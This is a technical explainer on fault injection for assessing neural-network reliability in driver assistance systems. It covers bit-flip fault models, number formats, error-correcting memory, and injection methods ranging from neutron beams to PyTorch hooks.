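# Fault injection for assessing the reliability of neural networks in driver assistance systems

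## What fault injection tests in a driver assistance system

In fault injection, engineers deliberately put a known fault into a system and record what the system does. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) describes using the method to observe how a system behaves under a fault and to check that its fault-tolerance mechanisms work. Driver assistance systems keep a car in its lane, hold its distance from the car ahead or brake for an obstacle while a human driver stays responsible. Many of them use convolutional neural networks to find lane lines, vehicles and pedestrians in camera images, and a wrong output from such a network can turn the steering wheel. The relevant faults are mainly accidental, such as a memory bit changed by radiation, a worn-out circuit or a mislabeled training image.

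### From the camera image to the steering wheel

Lane centering assistance keeps a car in the middle of its lane. Hegde, Selvaraj and colleagues (2026) built a simulated version for *Early Reliability Assessment of AI-based Automotive Systems*. A camera at the front of the car delivers 20 frames a second, each 1,280 by 720 pixels. Every frame goes into YOLOP, a neural network that detects objects such as vehicles and pedestrians and marks the drivable area and the lane lines. Lane centering uses only the lane lines.

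At this point the output is still a set of pixels that belong to lane lines. Ordinary image processing turns it into a distance. The software cuts out a trapezoid of road ahead of the car and transforms it into a bird's-eye view. A histogram of the lane-line pixels gives the starting points of the left and right lines. A chain of small windows (eight, for example) follows each line, and the mean position of the pixels in one window determines where the next one goes. The software then fits a second-order polynomial to each line, computes the lane centre from the two curves, and converts pixels into metres.

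The controller needs one number from all this: *e*, the sideways offset of the lane centre at a point some distance *l* ahead of the car. It sets the steering wheel angle to

δ = −arctan(*e* / *l*) × *r*

where *r* is the ratio between the largest angle of the steering wheel and the largest steering angle of the car. With assumed values of 10 metres for *l* and 15 for *r*, an offset of half a metre calls for about 43 degrees at the steering wheel. If the half metre is an artefact of a fault, the formula gives the same 43 degrees.

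Production systems have more stages. *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests OpenPilot, an open-source system that steers and controls speed under the driver's supervision. Its network, Supercombo, combines camera, radar and GPS inputs to estimate the lane geometry, the state of the vehicle ahead and a predicted path for the car. Two planners, one for speed and one for steering, use these estimates to produce commands, which reach the vehicle over CAN, the data bus that connects a car's electronic units. In both systems, the car's movement changes the next camera image, so a steering error also changes the network's next input.

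### Weights, activations and training

A convolutional network is a chain of layers, most of which consist of small filters. A filter for a colour image might have a 3 by 3 grid of numbers, called weights, for each of the three colour channels, 27 weights in all. The network lays the filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it, adds up the products, then moves the filter along and repeats. It usually applies a simple function to each sum, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The resulting values are called activations, and all the activations from one filter form a feature map. The next layer applies its own filters to these maps. In YOLOP, a backbone of 14 layers extracts features from the image, a neck of 19 layers combines and refines them, and a separate head produces the result for each of the three tasks.

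In *Reliability of Deep Neural Networks*, Ruospo, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025) injected faults into Tiny YOLO, a small object detector with about 8.8 million weights, each stored as a 32-bit number. Its first layer has 432 weights (16 filters of 27), and its largest has 4.7 million. A 27-weight filter that moves over a 1,280 by 720 image one pixel at a time produces more than 900,000 activations. If one of its weights is wrong, that weight is used to compute all of them, in every frame. A wrong activation initially affects only one point of one map in one frame, although later layers can spread the error.

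Training sets the network's weights. A training program runs the network on images that people have annotated with the correct answers, measures how far the output is from the annotations, and changes each weight slightly to reduce the difference. It repeats this many times over the whole collection of images. During inference, which happens later in the car, the weights stay fixed and the network computes new activations for each image. A fault in training can end up in the weights of every car that receives the network, whereas a memory fault during inference affects one car.

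### Fault, error and failure

The usual definitions of failure, error and fault come from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A failure is an event in which a system's service departs from the correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of an error.

If a cosmic-ray particle flips one bit of a YOLOP weight in the car's memory, the flip is a fault. The fault is dormant until the network uses that weight. When a layer multiplies by the wrong number while processing the next frame, the fault becomes active and fills a feature map with wrong activations, which are errors. These errors may disappear within a layer or two, or they may shift some lane-line pixels, move the computed lane centre by half a metre and turn the steering wheel. If the car drifts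 out of its lane, the lane centering system has failed.

A weight corrupted by a particle strike stays wrong in memory after the particle has passed. Zhao and colleagues stress that a transient disturbance to weights in DRAM, a computer's main memory, therefore corrupts frame after frame. At 20 frames a second, a weight that stays wrong throughout one of the 23-second drives in the simulation by Hegde and colleagues corrupts the input to about 460 steering decisions.

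What counts as a failure depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. For the controller that uses its output, the network has already failed when it delivers a misplaced lane line. Avižienis and colleagues define a component's failure as a fault in the larger system that contains it. A claim that some percentage of faults "caused failures" therefore means little until the author names the service that failed, such as the network's detections or the car's path.

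Many errors never reach that boundary, in which case the fault is masked. The hardware, the software or the rest of the vehicle can mask a fault. Hegde and colleagues injected more than seven million bit flips into the weights of YOLOP, and none of the flips in layers 15 to 33 moved the lane centre in any of nine road scenes. This is partly because some of these layers mainly serve the network's other two tasks, detecting objects and the drivable area. The flips were masked for lane centering, but this result does not show whether they would make the network miss a pedestrian.

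A network that picks the most likely of ten labels can mask a small disturbance, because the top label often stays the same. Supercombo's last layers instead compute continuous quantities, such as distance and speed, as linear sums, and Zhao and colleagues point out that such layers cannot mask distortions from earlier in the network.

### The parts of an injection experiment

Every fault injection experiment needs a workload, a fault model and a golden run. The workload is the set of images or drives that the system processes. The fault model specifies what to change, where, when and for how long. The golden run is an execution without any injected fault. Testers inject the fault, observe chosen outputs and compare them with the golden run. A campaign is a planned series of injections under the same conditions.

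Ruospo and colleagues first run the intact network on all test images and store its predictions. Then, for each bit in a list of fault sites, they change the bit, run all the images again, log every difference from the stored predictions, and restore the bit before moving to the next. If they didn't restore it, faults would accumulate from one run to the next, and nobody could tell which fault caused which effect.

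Their experiment and the driving experiment of Hegde and colleagues fill in the same parts very differently:

| Part | Detector on still images | Lane centering in a simulated drive |
|---|---|---|
| Golden run | Predictions of the intact Tiny YOLO | One fault-free drive through each scene |
| Fault model | One bit of a weight stuck at 0 or at 1 | Bit flip in a weight |
| Workload | Seven photographs | Nine scenes of 23 seconds: straight road, winding road and a vehicle cutting in, each by day, by night and in rain |
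| Injection | Before the network processes the images | Before the drive starts, one fault per drive |
| Observation | Number, labels and positions of detected objects | Steering wheel angle, lateral acceleration, lane deviation, ride comfort |
| Comparison | Image by image | Against the fault-free drive in the same scene |

The workload can change the result as much as the fault does. One of the seven photographs, a crowded scene of several horses, produced far more harmful outcomes than the others, whichever layer held the fault. In one case, the faulty network detected a single sheep. Seven photographs are too few to estimate how often such scenes occur on the road, but they show that fault injection on easy images can make a network look more robust than it is.

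The golden run, a drive without injected faults, is needed to distinguish the effects of a fault from normal driving. On the winding road in daylight, the simulated car turned its steering wheel by up to 1.18 radians, about 68 degrees, without any fault. An observer who saw only the faulty drives might mistake that angle for an effect of a fault.

### Accuracy, hard scenes and faults

Fault injection tests whether the car stays safe when something inside the driver assistance system, or in the way it was made, is wrong. People often use "reliable" to mean two other things, which fault injection does not address. One is accuracy on sound hardware, which engineers measure by running the network on annotated test images and counting its mistakes. Ruospo and colleagues note that such models are never 100% accurate, even without faults. The other is how well the network copes with hard scenes,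 such as darkness, rain or a lorry covering the lane markings. In those cases the system works exactly as built, and the difficulty comes from the scene.

An experiment by Zhao and colleagues shows why fault injection needs fault-free runs, called golden runs, for comparison. They drove OpenPilot through four simulated traffic scenes. The car left its lane in 1% of the runs without faults and in 1% of the runs with two bits flipped in randomly chosen weights, so the comparison gives no sign that random flips added any lane departures. Without the golden runs, the researchers could have blamed the flips for the whole 1%. When they selected flips for their effect and triggered them at dangerous moments, the faults raised the figure to 76%.

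The effect of a hardware fault can depend on the driving scene. In the YOLOP experiments, the largest error in the lane centre was about 4 centimetres on the straight road, 50 centimetres on the winding road and 1.3 metres when another vehicle cut in. An injection campaign should therefore include hard scenes, each with its own golden run. A good accuracy score does not replace the campaign. Ruospo and colleagues conclude that engineers must analyse every network separately, and that even updating the weights could change the assessment. A retrained network therefore has to go through injection again, even if it makes fewer mistakes on clean hardware.

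In the car industry this concern comes under functional safety, which means the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. The governing standard is ISO 26262, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2011 and revised in 2018. It includes fault injection among its tests. Under the standard, engineers list the hazardous events a system could cause and rate each for the severity of the injuries, how often the car is in a situation where the event could do harm, and how well a driver could still prevent the harm. Together the ratings give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, from A (lowest) to D (highest), which determines how rigorous development and testing must be. Sudden full steering at motorway speed would be a candidate for D if it could kill, if cars spend much of their time in such traffic,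 and if hardly any driver could correct it. If most drivers could correct it, the level would drop to C. Events rated below A require only ordinary quality management.

### From circuit boards to neural networks

Fault injection began in the 1970s with hardware. Engineers shorted connections on a circuit board and watched what the system did. Later they aimed radiation at chosen parts of the board. They then found that software could imitate many of the same faults by overwriting memory or processor registers while a program ran. This method was cheaper and easier to repeat.

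Researchers were late to apply fault injection to neural networks, partly because they thought the networks' many parallel and redundant computations made them robust to a single wrong value. Ruospo and colleagues counted publications on the reliability of neural networks in the IEEE Xplore library and found a small, steady number from 2000 and a clear rise from 2018. The count isn't adjusted for the growth of neural network research overall, but they also credit the rise to results from 2017 and 2018 showing that a single corrupted bit can change a network's prediction. Around the same time, another group exposed graphics processors running a detection network to a neutron beam. Software tools soon followed, including TensorFI for TensorFlow in 2018 and PyTorchFI for PyTorch in 2020. The injector that Hegde and colleagues connect to a driving simulator is based on PyTorchFI.

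Neural networks also introduced new targets for fault injection. Yu and colleagues point out that developers write the decision logic of conventional software into the source code, while a network derives its logic from data. Faults can therefore enter through the training data. A tester can shift the box around a pedestrian, delete it or add a redundant one, train a network on the altered data, and compare it with a golden model, which is trained on the data without the injected faults.

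Fault injection can also target the training run. In this case the data is sound, but the fault is in the machines or the program that compute the weights. Yu and colleagues cite a report by Meta of more than 100 failures during the training of OPT-175B, a large language model. Training a lane detector takes far less hardware, so that number does not apply to it, but the report does show that machines can fail during a long training run.

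Most of the experiments described so far change the trained network's weights or activations during inference, partly because these faults are quick to test. Tiny YOLO took about 200 milliseconds per image on the server that Ruospo and colleagues used, so testing one fault on all seven photographs takes about a second and a half. Testing a fault in the training data requires training the network again first.

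## Choosing which hardware faults to imitate

A tester who uses software to change one bit of a weight needs to know what would change it in a car, even though the software can make the change without that information. The physical cause determines how many bits change together, how long they stay wrong and whether the car's memory would correct them before the network reads them.

### Physical causes and their fault models

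High-energy particles from cosmic radiation occasionally leave enough charge in a chip to change a stored bit or a signal inside an arithmetic circuit. Engineers call this a soft error because it doesn't damage the circuit. A low supply voltage can have the same effect because it reduces the difference between the voltages that represent 0 and 1. Zhao and colleagues name both as causes of bit flips in DRAM.

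Permanent faults come from damage or faulty manufacture. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026), a study of faulty graphics processors in the training of language models, lists defective chips that pass factory tests, weak structures that break early in a chip's life, and ageing. One form of ageing is electromigration, in which the current slowly carries metal atoms out of a wire. A damaged line may stay at 0 or 1 regardless of the signal it should carry. Lighter damage may only slow the signal, so that it sometimes arrives after the clock tick at which the next circuit reads it. Whether it arrives in time can depend on the voltage and clock frequency. Such a fault is called intermittent because its errors come and go, although the defect is always present.

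| Physical cause | Usual fault model | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Particle strike or low voltage in memory | Flip of one or several stored bits | Until something overwrites the value |
| Particle strike in arithmetic circuitry | Flip of one or several bits in a computed value | One computation |
| Defect or wear that fixes a signal | Stuck-at-0 or stuck-at-1 | Permanent, with an error whenever the correct bit differs |
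| Defect or wear that delays a signal | Intermittent fault with a stated activation rate | Permanent, with errors only under some conditions |

Tyagi and colleagues imitate an intermittent fault by giving it a rate *r* between 0 and 1, the probability that the defect produces a visible error in one training step. A rate of 1 describes a hard stuck-at fault, and a rate far below 1 describes a marginal circuit. The same rule works for inference if camera frames replace training steps. At 20 frames a second, an *r* of 0.01 would corrupt one frame every five seconds on average. But random draws at a fixed *r* scatter the errors evenly over time. A fault that appears only when the chip is hot would probably produce them in bursts, and several bad frames in a row may disturb the steering more than the same number spread over a minute.

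For stored weights, the stuck-at and bit-flip models are nearly equivalent. Weights don't change during inference, so a bit stuck at its existing value never causes an error, while a bit stuck at the opposite value has the same effect as a flip that is never corrected. If a campaign draws stuck-at-0 and stuck-at-1 faults equally often, half of them therefore have no effect. Ruospo, Bosio and colleagues (2020) avoided this in *Evaluating Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability depending on their Data Representation* by inverting the chosen bit whatever its value. The percentage of faults that cause errors can differ by a factor of two between the two procedures for the same network, so a reader has to check which one the tester used.

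### How long a wrong value lasts

A flipped weight corrupts frame after frame until software reloads the weights, which may not happen until the car next starts. A flipped activation lasts at most 50 milliseconds at 20 frames a second, because the network computes new activations for every image. The error can last longer in a network that passes internal values from one frame to the next.

A chip also temporarily copies many weights from DRAM into small, fast memories next to its arithmetic units and uses each copy several times. Hari, Rech and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Silent Data Corruption Rates Using a Two-Level Model*, point out that a bit flip in cached data may corrupt one instruction or many, depending on how often the program uses the data. The error lasts until the chip discards the copy and fetches the intact original.

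A fault model for bit flips in weights has to specify whether each flip lasts for one use, one frame or the rest of the drive. It also has to specify the duration of faults in activations, because a permanent defect in a multiplier corrupts some activations in every frame.

### What one flipped bit does to a number

A 32-bit floating-point number consists of a sign bit (bit 31), eight exponent bits (30 to 23) and 23 mantissa bits (22 to 0). If *s* is the sign bit, *E* the exponent read as a whole number and *f* the fraction given by the mantissa, the value of an ordinary number is

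(−1)^*s* × (1 + *f*) × 2^(*E* − 127)

For 0.5, *s* and *f* are 0 and *E* is 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping bit 30, the leading 0 of *E*, adds 128 to *E* and changes the value to 2¹²⁷, about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Flipping the lowest mantissa bit changes the value by only 2⁻²⁴, about 6 × 10⁻⁸.

| Bit flipped in 0.5 | New value |
|---|---|
| 31 (sign) | −0.5 |
| 30 (highest exponent bit) | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| 29 | 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
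| 23 (lowest exponent bit) | 1.0 |
| 22 (highest mantissa bit) | 0.75 |
| 0 (lowest mantissa bit) | 0.50000006 |

Of the 32 possible flips, only the one in bit 30 more than doubles 0.5. Most weights are similar. Bit 30 is 0 in every number with a magnitude below 2, and the weights in the 2020 experiment all lay between −0.6 and 0.6. The exponent bits just below it are usually 1, so flipping one of them shrinks the weight to almost nothing. For weights between 1 and 2, flipping bit 30 sets every exponent bit to 1, a pattern the format reserves for infinity and NaN ("not a number", the code for an invalid result).

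Injection results agree with the arithmetic. In *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications*, Li, Hari and colleagues flipped single bits in a simulated chip that ran four image classifiers. Flips in the high exponent bits were the most likely to change the top label, and flips from 0 to 1 did so more often than flips from 1 to 0. In the Tiny YOLO campaign, Ruospo and colleagues traced every unsafe outcome (a changed number of objects, a wrong label, or a shift of more than 5% in the top object's position) to an exponent bit. *Unicorn-CIM* (2025), a study of chips that compute inside their memory, also reports damage from sign-bit errors, though less than from exponent errors.

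In the OpenPilot experiment, two flips in randomly chosen weights left the rate of lane departures at 1%, but Zhao and colleagues flipped only sign bits in these comparison runs. A sign flip changes a weight by twice its magnitude and never produces an enormous value, so the 1% is not evidence that the system would tolerate random flips in its exponent bits.

The effect of a bit flip depends on how a number format allocates its bits as well as on its length. The 16-bit format FP16 has five exponent bits, and flipping the highest one turns 0.5 into 32,768. BF16 is also 16 bits long but has eight exponent bits, like FP32, so the same flip gives about 1.7 × 10³⁸ in both.

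An 8-bit integer holds one of 256 steps, from −128 to 127, and a separate scaling factor sets the size of each step. Because the integer has no exponent, flipping its top bit always moves the value by 128 steps. If the weights of a layer lie between −0.6 and 0.6, a step is about 0.0047. A weight of 0.5 is then step 106, and a flip in its top bit moves it to step −22, or about −0.10. The error is serious for that weight, but the new value stays within the layer's normal range. *The Weight of a Bit* (2026), which examines embedded networks under electromagnetic interference, likewise credits the scaling factor with keeping a single flip from dominating a feature map. However, the scaling factor is also a stored number, and if it is in floating point, one flip in its exponent can rescale every weight that shares it.

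Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues (2026), in *From Arithmetic to Logic*, derive the expected error for the case in which every bit flips independently with probability *p*. For a *B*-bit integer weight, the variance of the error, in squared steps, is

*p*(1 − *p*) × (4^*B* − 1) / 3

With eight bits, the fraction equals 21,845, and the top bit contributes 16,384 of that, or three quarters. The bits' effects add up, each in proportion to the square of its place value. In floating point, flipping an exponent bit multiplies the weight instead, so the error depends on the weight's value, and a few rare flips can dominate the average. The floating-point calculation also leaves out infinities and NaNs, which have no finite size to average.

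Fixed-point numbers, which reserve a set number of bits for the whole part and the rest for the fraction, show the effect of range especially well. In 2020, Ruospo and colleagues converted the weights of LeNet-5, a small network that classifies handwritten digits, into five such formats. Two had 16 fractional bits, but the wider one had 15 bits for the whole part and the narrower one had a single bit. Without faults, both classified as accurately as the original. With faults in the first layer, the wider format had about 150 times the narrower one's rate of unsafe outcomes (here a different top label, or a change of more than 5% in its confidence score). No weight exceeded 0.6, so the extra 14 bits carried no information, but a fault in the largest of them could add 16,384 to a weight. Ordinary 32-bit floating point had about twelve times the narrower format's rate and a twelfth of the wider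 one's.

The chip simulation by Li and colleagues gave a similar result for computed values. Faults changed the top label 260 times as often in a 32-bit format with 21 bits for range as in one with five. Their summary calls these exponent bits, but the tested formats they list with that division are fixed-point. The difference between the 32-bit and FP16 floating-point formats varied by network. For the classifier NiN, 1.62% of faults changed the top label in the 32-bit format and 0.28% in FP16. For AlexNet, the figures were 0.38% and 0.32%.

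The tester should inject faults into the network in the number format that the car will use. Developers often train a network in 32-bit floating point and convert it to 8-bit integers for the car. Tests on the 32-bit version would mostly measure the effect of faults in exponent bits, which the converted weights do not have.

### Error-correcting memory

Some memories repair flipped bits before the network can read them. The most common scheme, SECDED (single error correction, double error detection), stores extra check bits with each block of data, typically eight for every 64 data bits. The data and check bits together form a code word, and any two valid code words differ in at least four bits. If one bit flips, the result is closer to the original than to any other valid word, and the memory controller restores the original. Two flips can leave the result equally far from several valid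 words, and the controller then reports an error that it cannot correct. Three flips can bring the result within one bit of a wrong valid word, in which case the controller changes it to that word and reports a successful correction.

*GPUThor* (2026) studied attacks that repeatedly access memory rows until neighbouring bits flip. On one model of graphics card, it recorded two cases of three flips within 16 bytes, enough to get past this kind of protection. Because the attacks were deliberate, these counts don't show how often accidental faults would produce such flips.

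Single flips in weights are thus relevant only if the weights spend time in memory without error correction, as Ruospo and colleagues acknowledge. Hegde and colleagues injected more than seven million flips into YOLOP, and these represent faults in a car with such memory or in an unprotected copy of a weight. Ruospo and colleagues argue that correction can be too costly for cheap embedded systems, and Bacellar and colleagues make the same point about chips with a tight power budget. Neither group counts how many driver assistance computers lack error correction, so the tester has to check whether the actual unit's memory has it.

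Zhao and colleagues chose double flips because SECDED cannot correct them. It does detect them, so the experiment measures what a car with working SECDED would do if it kept driving on the corrupted weights despite the error report. The two flips must fall in the same code word, or the controller would correct each of them separately. A code word protects a 64-bit block, which holds only two 32-bit weights, but the search that Zhao and colleagues used picks bits for their effect on the predicted path, regardless of location. The 76% rate of lane departures therefore applies to selected double flips without effective error correction.

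For a car whose memory uses SECDED, a more useful double-flip test puts both flips in one code word and checks whether the driver assistance system reacts to the error report in time. Such a pair can also build up over time if the controller corrects only the value it delivers and leaves the first flipped bit in DRAM. A later flip in the same word then makes the error uncorrectable.

Error correction in memory protects only part of a chip. In the graphics processor that Hari and colleagues tested, it protected the DRAM, caches and registers from single bit flips, but not the small storage elements inside the arithmetic pipelines. On a chip like this, the remaining errors appear mainly in computed values, including activations.

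### How often a fault flips a single bit

Most injection tools make it easy to flip one bit, and many campaigns inject only single-bit flips. Bacellar and colleagues caution that their formulas, which assume independent flips, are a first approximation and do not hold for burst errors or failures of a whole memory line. There is now direct evidence that single flips are not the standard case for faults in a processor's logic.

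Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, simulated a graphics processor for data centres down to its individual logic gates. They fixed one signal at a time at 0 or 1, ran 63 small programs that add, multiply and multiply matrices, and compared the output memory with a fault-free run. The campaign took more than three million simulator hours. About 25,000 runs ended in silent data corruption, meaning wrong output without any error signal, and another 28,000 stopped responding or raised an error. The silent cases contained some 600 million wrong values:

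| Corrupted value | Share |
|---|---|
| Zero in every bit | 50.68% |
| An ordinary but wrong number | 48.31% |
| Positive or negative infinity | 0.62% |
| NaN | 0.39% |

Single-bit flips never made up more than 40% of the ordinary wrong numbers, and so no more than about a fifth of all corrupted values. Flips were also less common in the more significant bits and rarest in the exponent. Tung and colleagues attribute this to the exponent circuitry, which is simpler than the mantissa's. The wrong values also tended to recur at regular intervals in memory, which affects where a tester should inject them.

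These are shares of wrong values, and a single fault can produce many of them, with an average of about 24,000 per silent case. Faults in the control logic often corrupted 20% to 75% of the output of one of the two simulated processor cores, so they have a large effect on the shares in the table. They also produced most of the zeros, partly because the experiment started with the output memory full of zeros, and a cancelled computation left them in place. In a car that reuses its memory, the same fault might instead leave activations from an earlier frame there.

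The faults in this study are permanent defects, so the distribution may not apply to particle strikes. To study those, Hari and colleagues put a graphics processor in a neutron beam for more than 15 hours, with error correction switched on, and recorded the errors in the results of individual instructions. For integer addition, 77% of the errors were single-bit flips. For the floating-point multiply-add, the basic operation of a convolution, every error affected two or more bits. However, the published rates suggest that there were only about eight multiply-add errors, so the true share of single-bit flips could be as high as about 30%. The chip was also of an older generation.

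Hari and colleagues injected errors into a set of general computing programs. Single-bit and double-bit flips had similar effects, but random values, which stood for flips of three or more bits, often led to a different mix of outcomes. Adding double-bit flips to a fault injection campaign may therefore do little to represent larger corruptions.

Single-flip campaigns remain mostly useful for studying flips in unprotected weight memory, because the gate-level study concerns logic and does not show that memory cells fail in the same way. The finding that exponent bits are the most dangerous also still holds, because it describes the effect of a flip once it has happened. But it no longer implies that a faulty arithmetic unit will do most of its harm through the exponent. A campaign that picks bits of a 32-bit number at random puts a quarter of its flips in the exponent, which is too many if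 logic faults affect those bits least often.

Single-flip campaigns support even weaker conclusions about the kind of harm faults cause. Flipping single exponent bits mainly tests a network against enormous values. It hardly tests what happens when part of a feature map is set to zero, which could plausibly make the network miss a pedestrian. It can also make a safety mechanism that looks for abnormally large values seem more effective than it is, since zero lies within the normal range of most layers. A check for infinity and NaN would have caught only about 1% of the wrong values in the gate-level study. The share of single flips that a network masks cannot be used as the share of logic faults it masks, and any failure rate in FIT calculated from it has the same flaw.

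Tung and colleagues propose that injectors draw errors from measured distributions. For each block of output values, the software would first choose between zeros, infinities, NaNs and ordinary flips, and then choose the number and position of the flipped bits. The probabilities would depend on the operation, the number format and the part of the chip that holds the fault. The overall percentages in the table are unsuitable for a driving campaign because they come from a data-centre processor and vary widely between its parts. Tyagi and colleagues, whose team overlaps with that of the gate-level study, also take their error patterns from hardware simulation, but they give single flips more weight than multiple ones. A tester without equivalent data for the car's own chip can still run separate campaigns with single flips, random values and blocks of zeros, and report how much the results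 differ.

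## Choosing where to inject, from the chip to the software framework

A fault can start when a particle strikes a transistor, but most injection tools simulate it by changing a number in a program. Testers can also inject faults at the levels in between, which include logic gates, registers, machine instructions and the software framework in which developers build the network, such as TensorFlow or PyTorch. Injecting at a lower level captures more of how the hardware affects a fault, but it takes longer and requires more knowledge of the chip.

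### Real chips in a particle beam

The most physical method is to run the network on a real chip in a beam of neutrons. *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues, 2022) reports such tests on two NVIDIA graphics processors. The beam delivered about 3.5 million neutrons per square centimetre per second, compared with about 13 per hour at sea level, so one hour in the beam equals roughly 110,000 years of natural exposure. The team kept errors below one per thousand runs, so two strikes in the same run were very unlikely. Dividing the number of errors by the neutrons received per square centimetre gives the chip's sensitivity, and multiplying that by the natural neutron flux gives a failure rate in FIT.

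A beam test records the outcome of a fault, but not where the neutron struck or how the error spread. Software compares each output with the correct one and restarts the network if it hangs, and a remote power switch restarts the computer if it stops responding. In every configuration, crashes and hangs were more common than silent wrong outputs. On the older card, the two-centimetre-wide beam missed the DRAM, so the measured rates apply to the processor but not to main memory. Beam tests also do not measure the effects of wear or manufacturing defects.

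### Simulated circuits

A gate-level simulation computes the signal at every logic gate. A register-transfer level (RTL) simulation is coarser and describes which values move between a chip's registers at each clock tick. In an RTL simulation, the tester can flip any register bit at any tick and trace the effects. In a survey cited by *RTL Fault Injection of a Deployed Graph Neural Network Trigger* (2026), Rech notes that RTL injection gives full observability and that software-level injection misses some failures in a program's flow of execution.

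RTL injection is slow. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues estimate that a simple RTL campaign on one configuration of matrix multiplication would take 480,000 hours. The simulation time also restricts the choice of network. *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* (2025) reports RTL injections into the pipeline registers of an accelerator, a chip specialised for neural networks. The networks were a three-layer classifier and LeNet, a compromise between simulation time and resemblance to real applications. The method is far too slow for running YOLOP on a 460-frame drive.

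RTL simulation also requires the chip's design, which manufacturers of commercial graphics processors rarely publish. NVDLA, NVIDIA's open-source accelerator, is an exception. *Late Breaking Result* (2025) describes a copy of it on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure to imitate another design. Extra circuitry forces wrong values onto chosen multipliers while the copy runs the image classifier ResNet-18. Without injection, the copy ran 2.5 times as fast as a single-threaded program on a desktop processor. Such emulation avoids most of the slowness of RTL simulation, but testers can inject only the faults that the extra circuitry supports.

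### Instructions on a graphics processor

SASSIFI and NVBitFI, two tools from NVIDIA, inject faults while a program runs on a real graphics processor. They add code that corrupts the result of a chosen machine instruction, for example by flipping one bit in the register that stores it. SASSIFI adds the code when the program is compiled. NVBitFI adds it to the compiled program as it runs, so the tester doesn't need the source code.

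An injection tool's speed depends heavily on the software around it. In *Fast and Accurate Error Simulation for CNNs against Soft Errors*, Bolchini, Cassano and colleagues (2022) cite a fivefold slowdown for SASSIFI, but a single run of the object detector YOLOv3 took them more than 15 minutes. At that rate, their planned 360,000 injections would have taken about ten years.

Instruction-level tools can inject faults only into parts of the chip that instructions can access, which excludes the scheduler and the memory buffers. A tester can still imitate some of the effects of faults in those parts. A graphics processor runs its threads in groups of 32, called warps, and one fault in the scheduler can corrupt the results of a whole warp. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues therefore modified NVBitFI to replace one result in all 32 threads with random values or zeros.

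### Values in the software framework

Framework-level tools change weights or activations directly. *TensorFI* (Chen, Narayanan and colleagues, 2020) copies the network's graph of operations so that each copied operation can corrupt its own output. The operation can flip a bit in one or all of the output values, or replace them with zeros or random numbers. PyTorch allows a lighter solution called a hook, a function that runs whenever a layer runs. *MRFI* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses hooks with a selector that picks the position, an error model that changes the value, and observers that measure the effect. An optional quantizer first converts values to integers, so that bits are flipped in the number format the car will use.

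Injecting faults in the software framework is fast. In a test of MRFI, a graphics processor took 86.8 seconds to process a set of images without faults and 87.9 seconds with one fault per run. The method is also nearly exact for a flipped bit in a stored weight, because the software holds the same number as the memory.

Software-level injection is much less exact for faults in computation. Tonetto, Traiola and colleagues (2026), in *ENFOR-SA*, note that such tools don't model how the hardware divides up the work, so they inject one wrong activation where a flipped register bit might cause many. The results can also depend on how a developer wrote the network. Beyer, Morozov and colleagues (2020), in *Fault Injectors for TensorFlow*, found that bit flips in additions harmed a traffic-sign classifier more than flips in multiplications. They suspect this is because the network's activation function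 ends in an addition. A chip that computes the whole function in one circuit might have no separate addition to corrupt.

Huang and colleagues checked MRFI against Saca-FI, which simulates an accelerator's architecture, on the classifier VGG-16. With both tools, flips in high exponent bits caused most of the wrong classifications, and accuracy fell similarly as the number of flips rose. Because they injected bit flips in both cases, the match supports MRFI's simulation of how flips affect the network but doesn't show that a faulty chip would produce single flips.

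### One injection, step by step

InjectTF2, one of two tools by Beyer and colleagues, flips bits in a layer's output. A single injection goes as follows:

1. Load the trained network, the test images and a configuration file that names the layer.
2. Run every image through the intact network. Store the predictions as the golden run, along with the selected layer's output for each image.
3. Pick one activation and one bit at random. Suppose the activation is 3.0, in 32-bit floating point, and the bit is 30. For numbers from 2 upwards, this bit is already 1, so the flip shrinks the activation to about 6 × 10⁻³⁹, practically zero.
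4. Put the changed activation into a copy of the stored output and run the remaining layers on it.
5. Compare the prediction with the golden run for the same image. Log the layer, position, bit, old and new values, and outcome.
6. Discard the copy and start the next injection from the intact stored output.

If the fault is in a weight, step 6 means writing the original bits back. An occasional fault-free run on one image is a useful check that the restored network still gives its golden prediction.

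Storing the layer's output saves time because the earlier layers run only once, but it can take up to 100 GB of memory. Step 5 uses the golden run rather than the correct labels, so that mistakes the network makes without an injected fault don't count as damage.

For a lane detector, the tester would compare the computed lane centre instead of a label. Counting how many activations differ is a poor substitute for comparing outputs. Huang and colleagues flipped one bit in the first layer of VGG-11 and found differences in nearly all activations of the last layers, yet accuracy stayed at 76.49% after flips in activations and fell only to 76.34% after flips in weights.

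### From a faulty register to faulty activations

Simulating only the hardware that holds the fault is one way to combine speed with hardware detail. Tonetto and colleagues run the network in PyTorch but send one small block of one layer to an RTL simulation of a systolic array, a grid of multiply-and-add units that pass values to their neighbours at each clock tick. The simulation flips a register bit, and PyTorch continues with the result. This took 6% longer on average than injection in software alone and was 569 times as fast as simulating the complete chip. The method still needs the array's RTL design and leaves out faults in the rest of the chip, such as its buffers and memory controllers.

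*FIdelity*, by He, Balaprakash and Li, covers transient flips in an accelerator's flip-flops, the circuits that each store one bit between clock ticks. The method requires only a block diagram and the order in which the accelerator processes its data. For each group of flip-flops, it identifies which activations use the value the group holds. The group's reuse factor is the largest number of activations that a fault there can make wrong.

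In the NVDLA configuration studied, 16 multiply-and-add units work in parallel, each on a different feature map. All 16 receive the same input in the same clock cycle, so a flipped bit in that input corrupts the same position in 16 consecutive feature maps. A weight goes to only one unit, which keeps it for 16 cycles while the inputs change. A flipped bit in the weight corrupts up to 16 neighbouring activations in one row of one map, or fewer if the flip occurs partway through those cycles.

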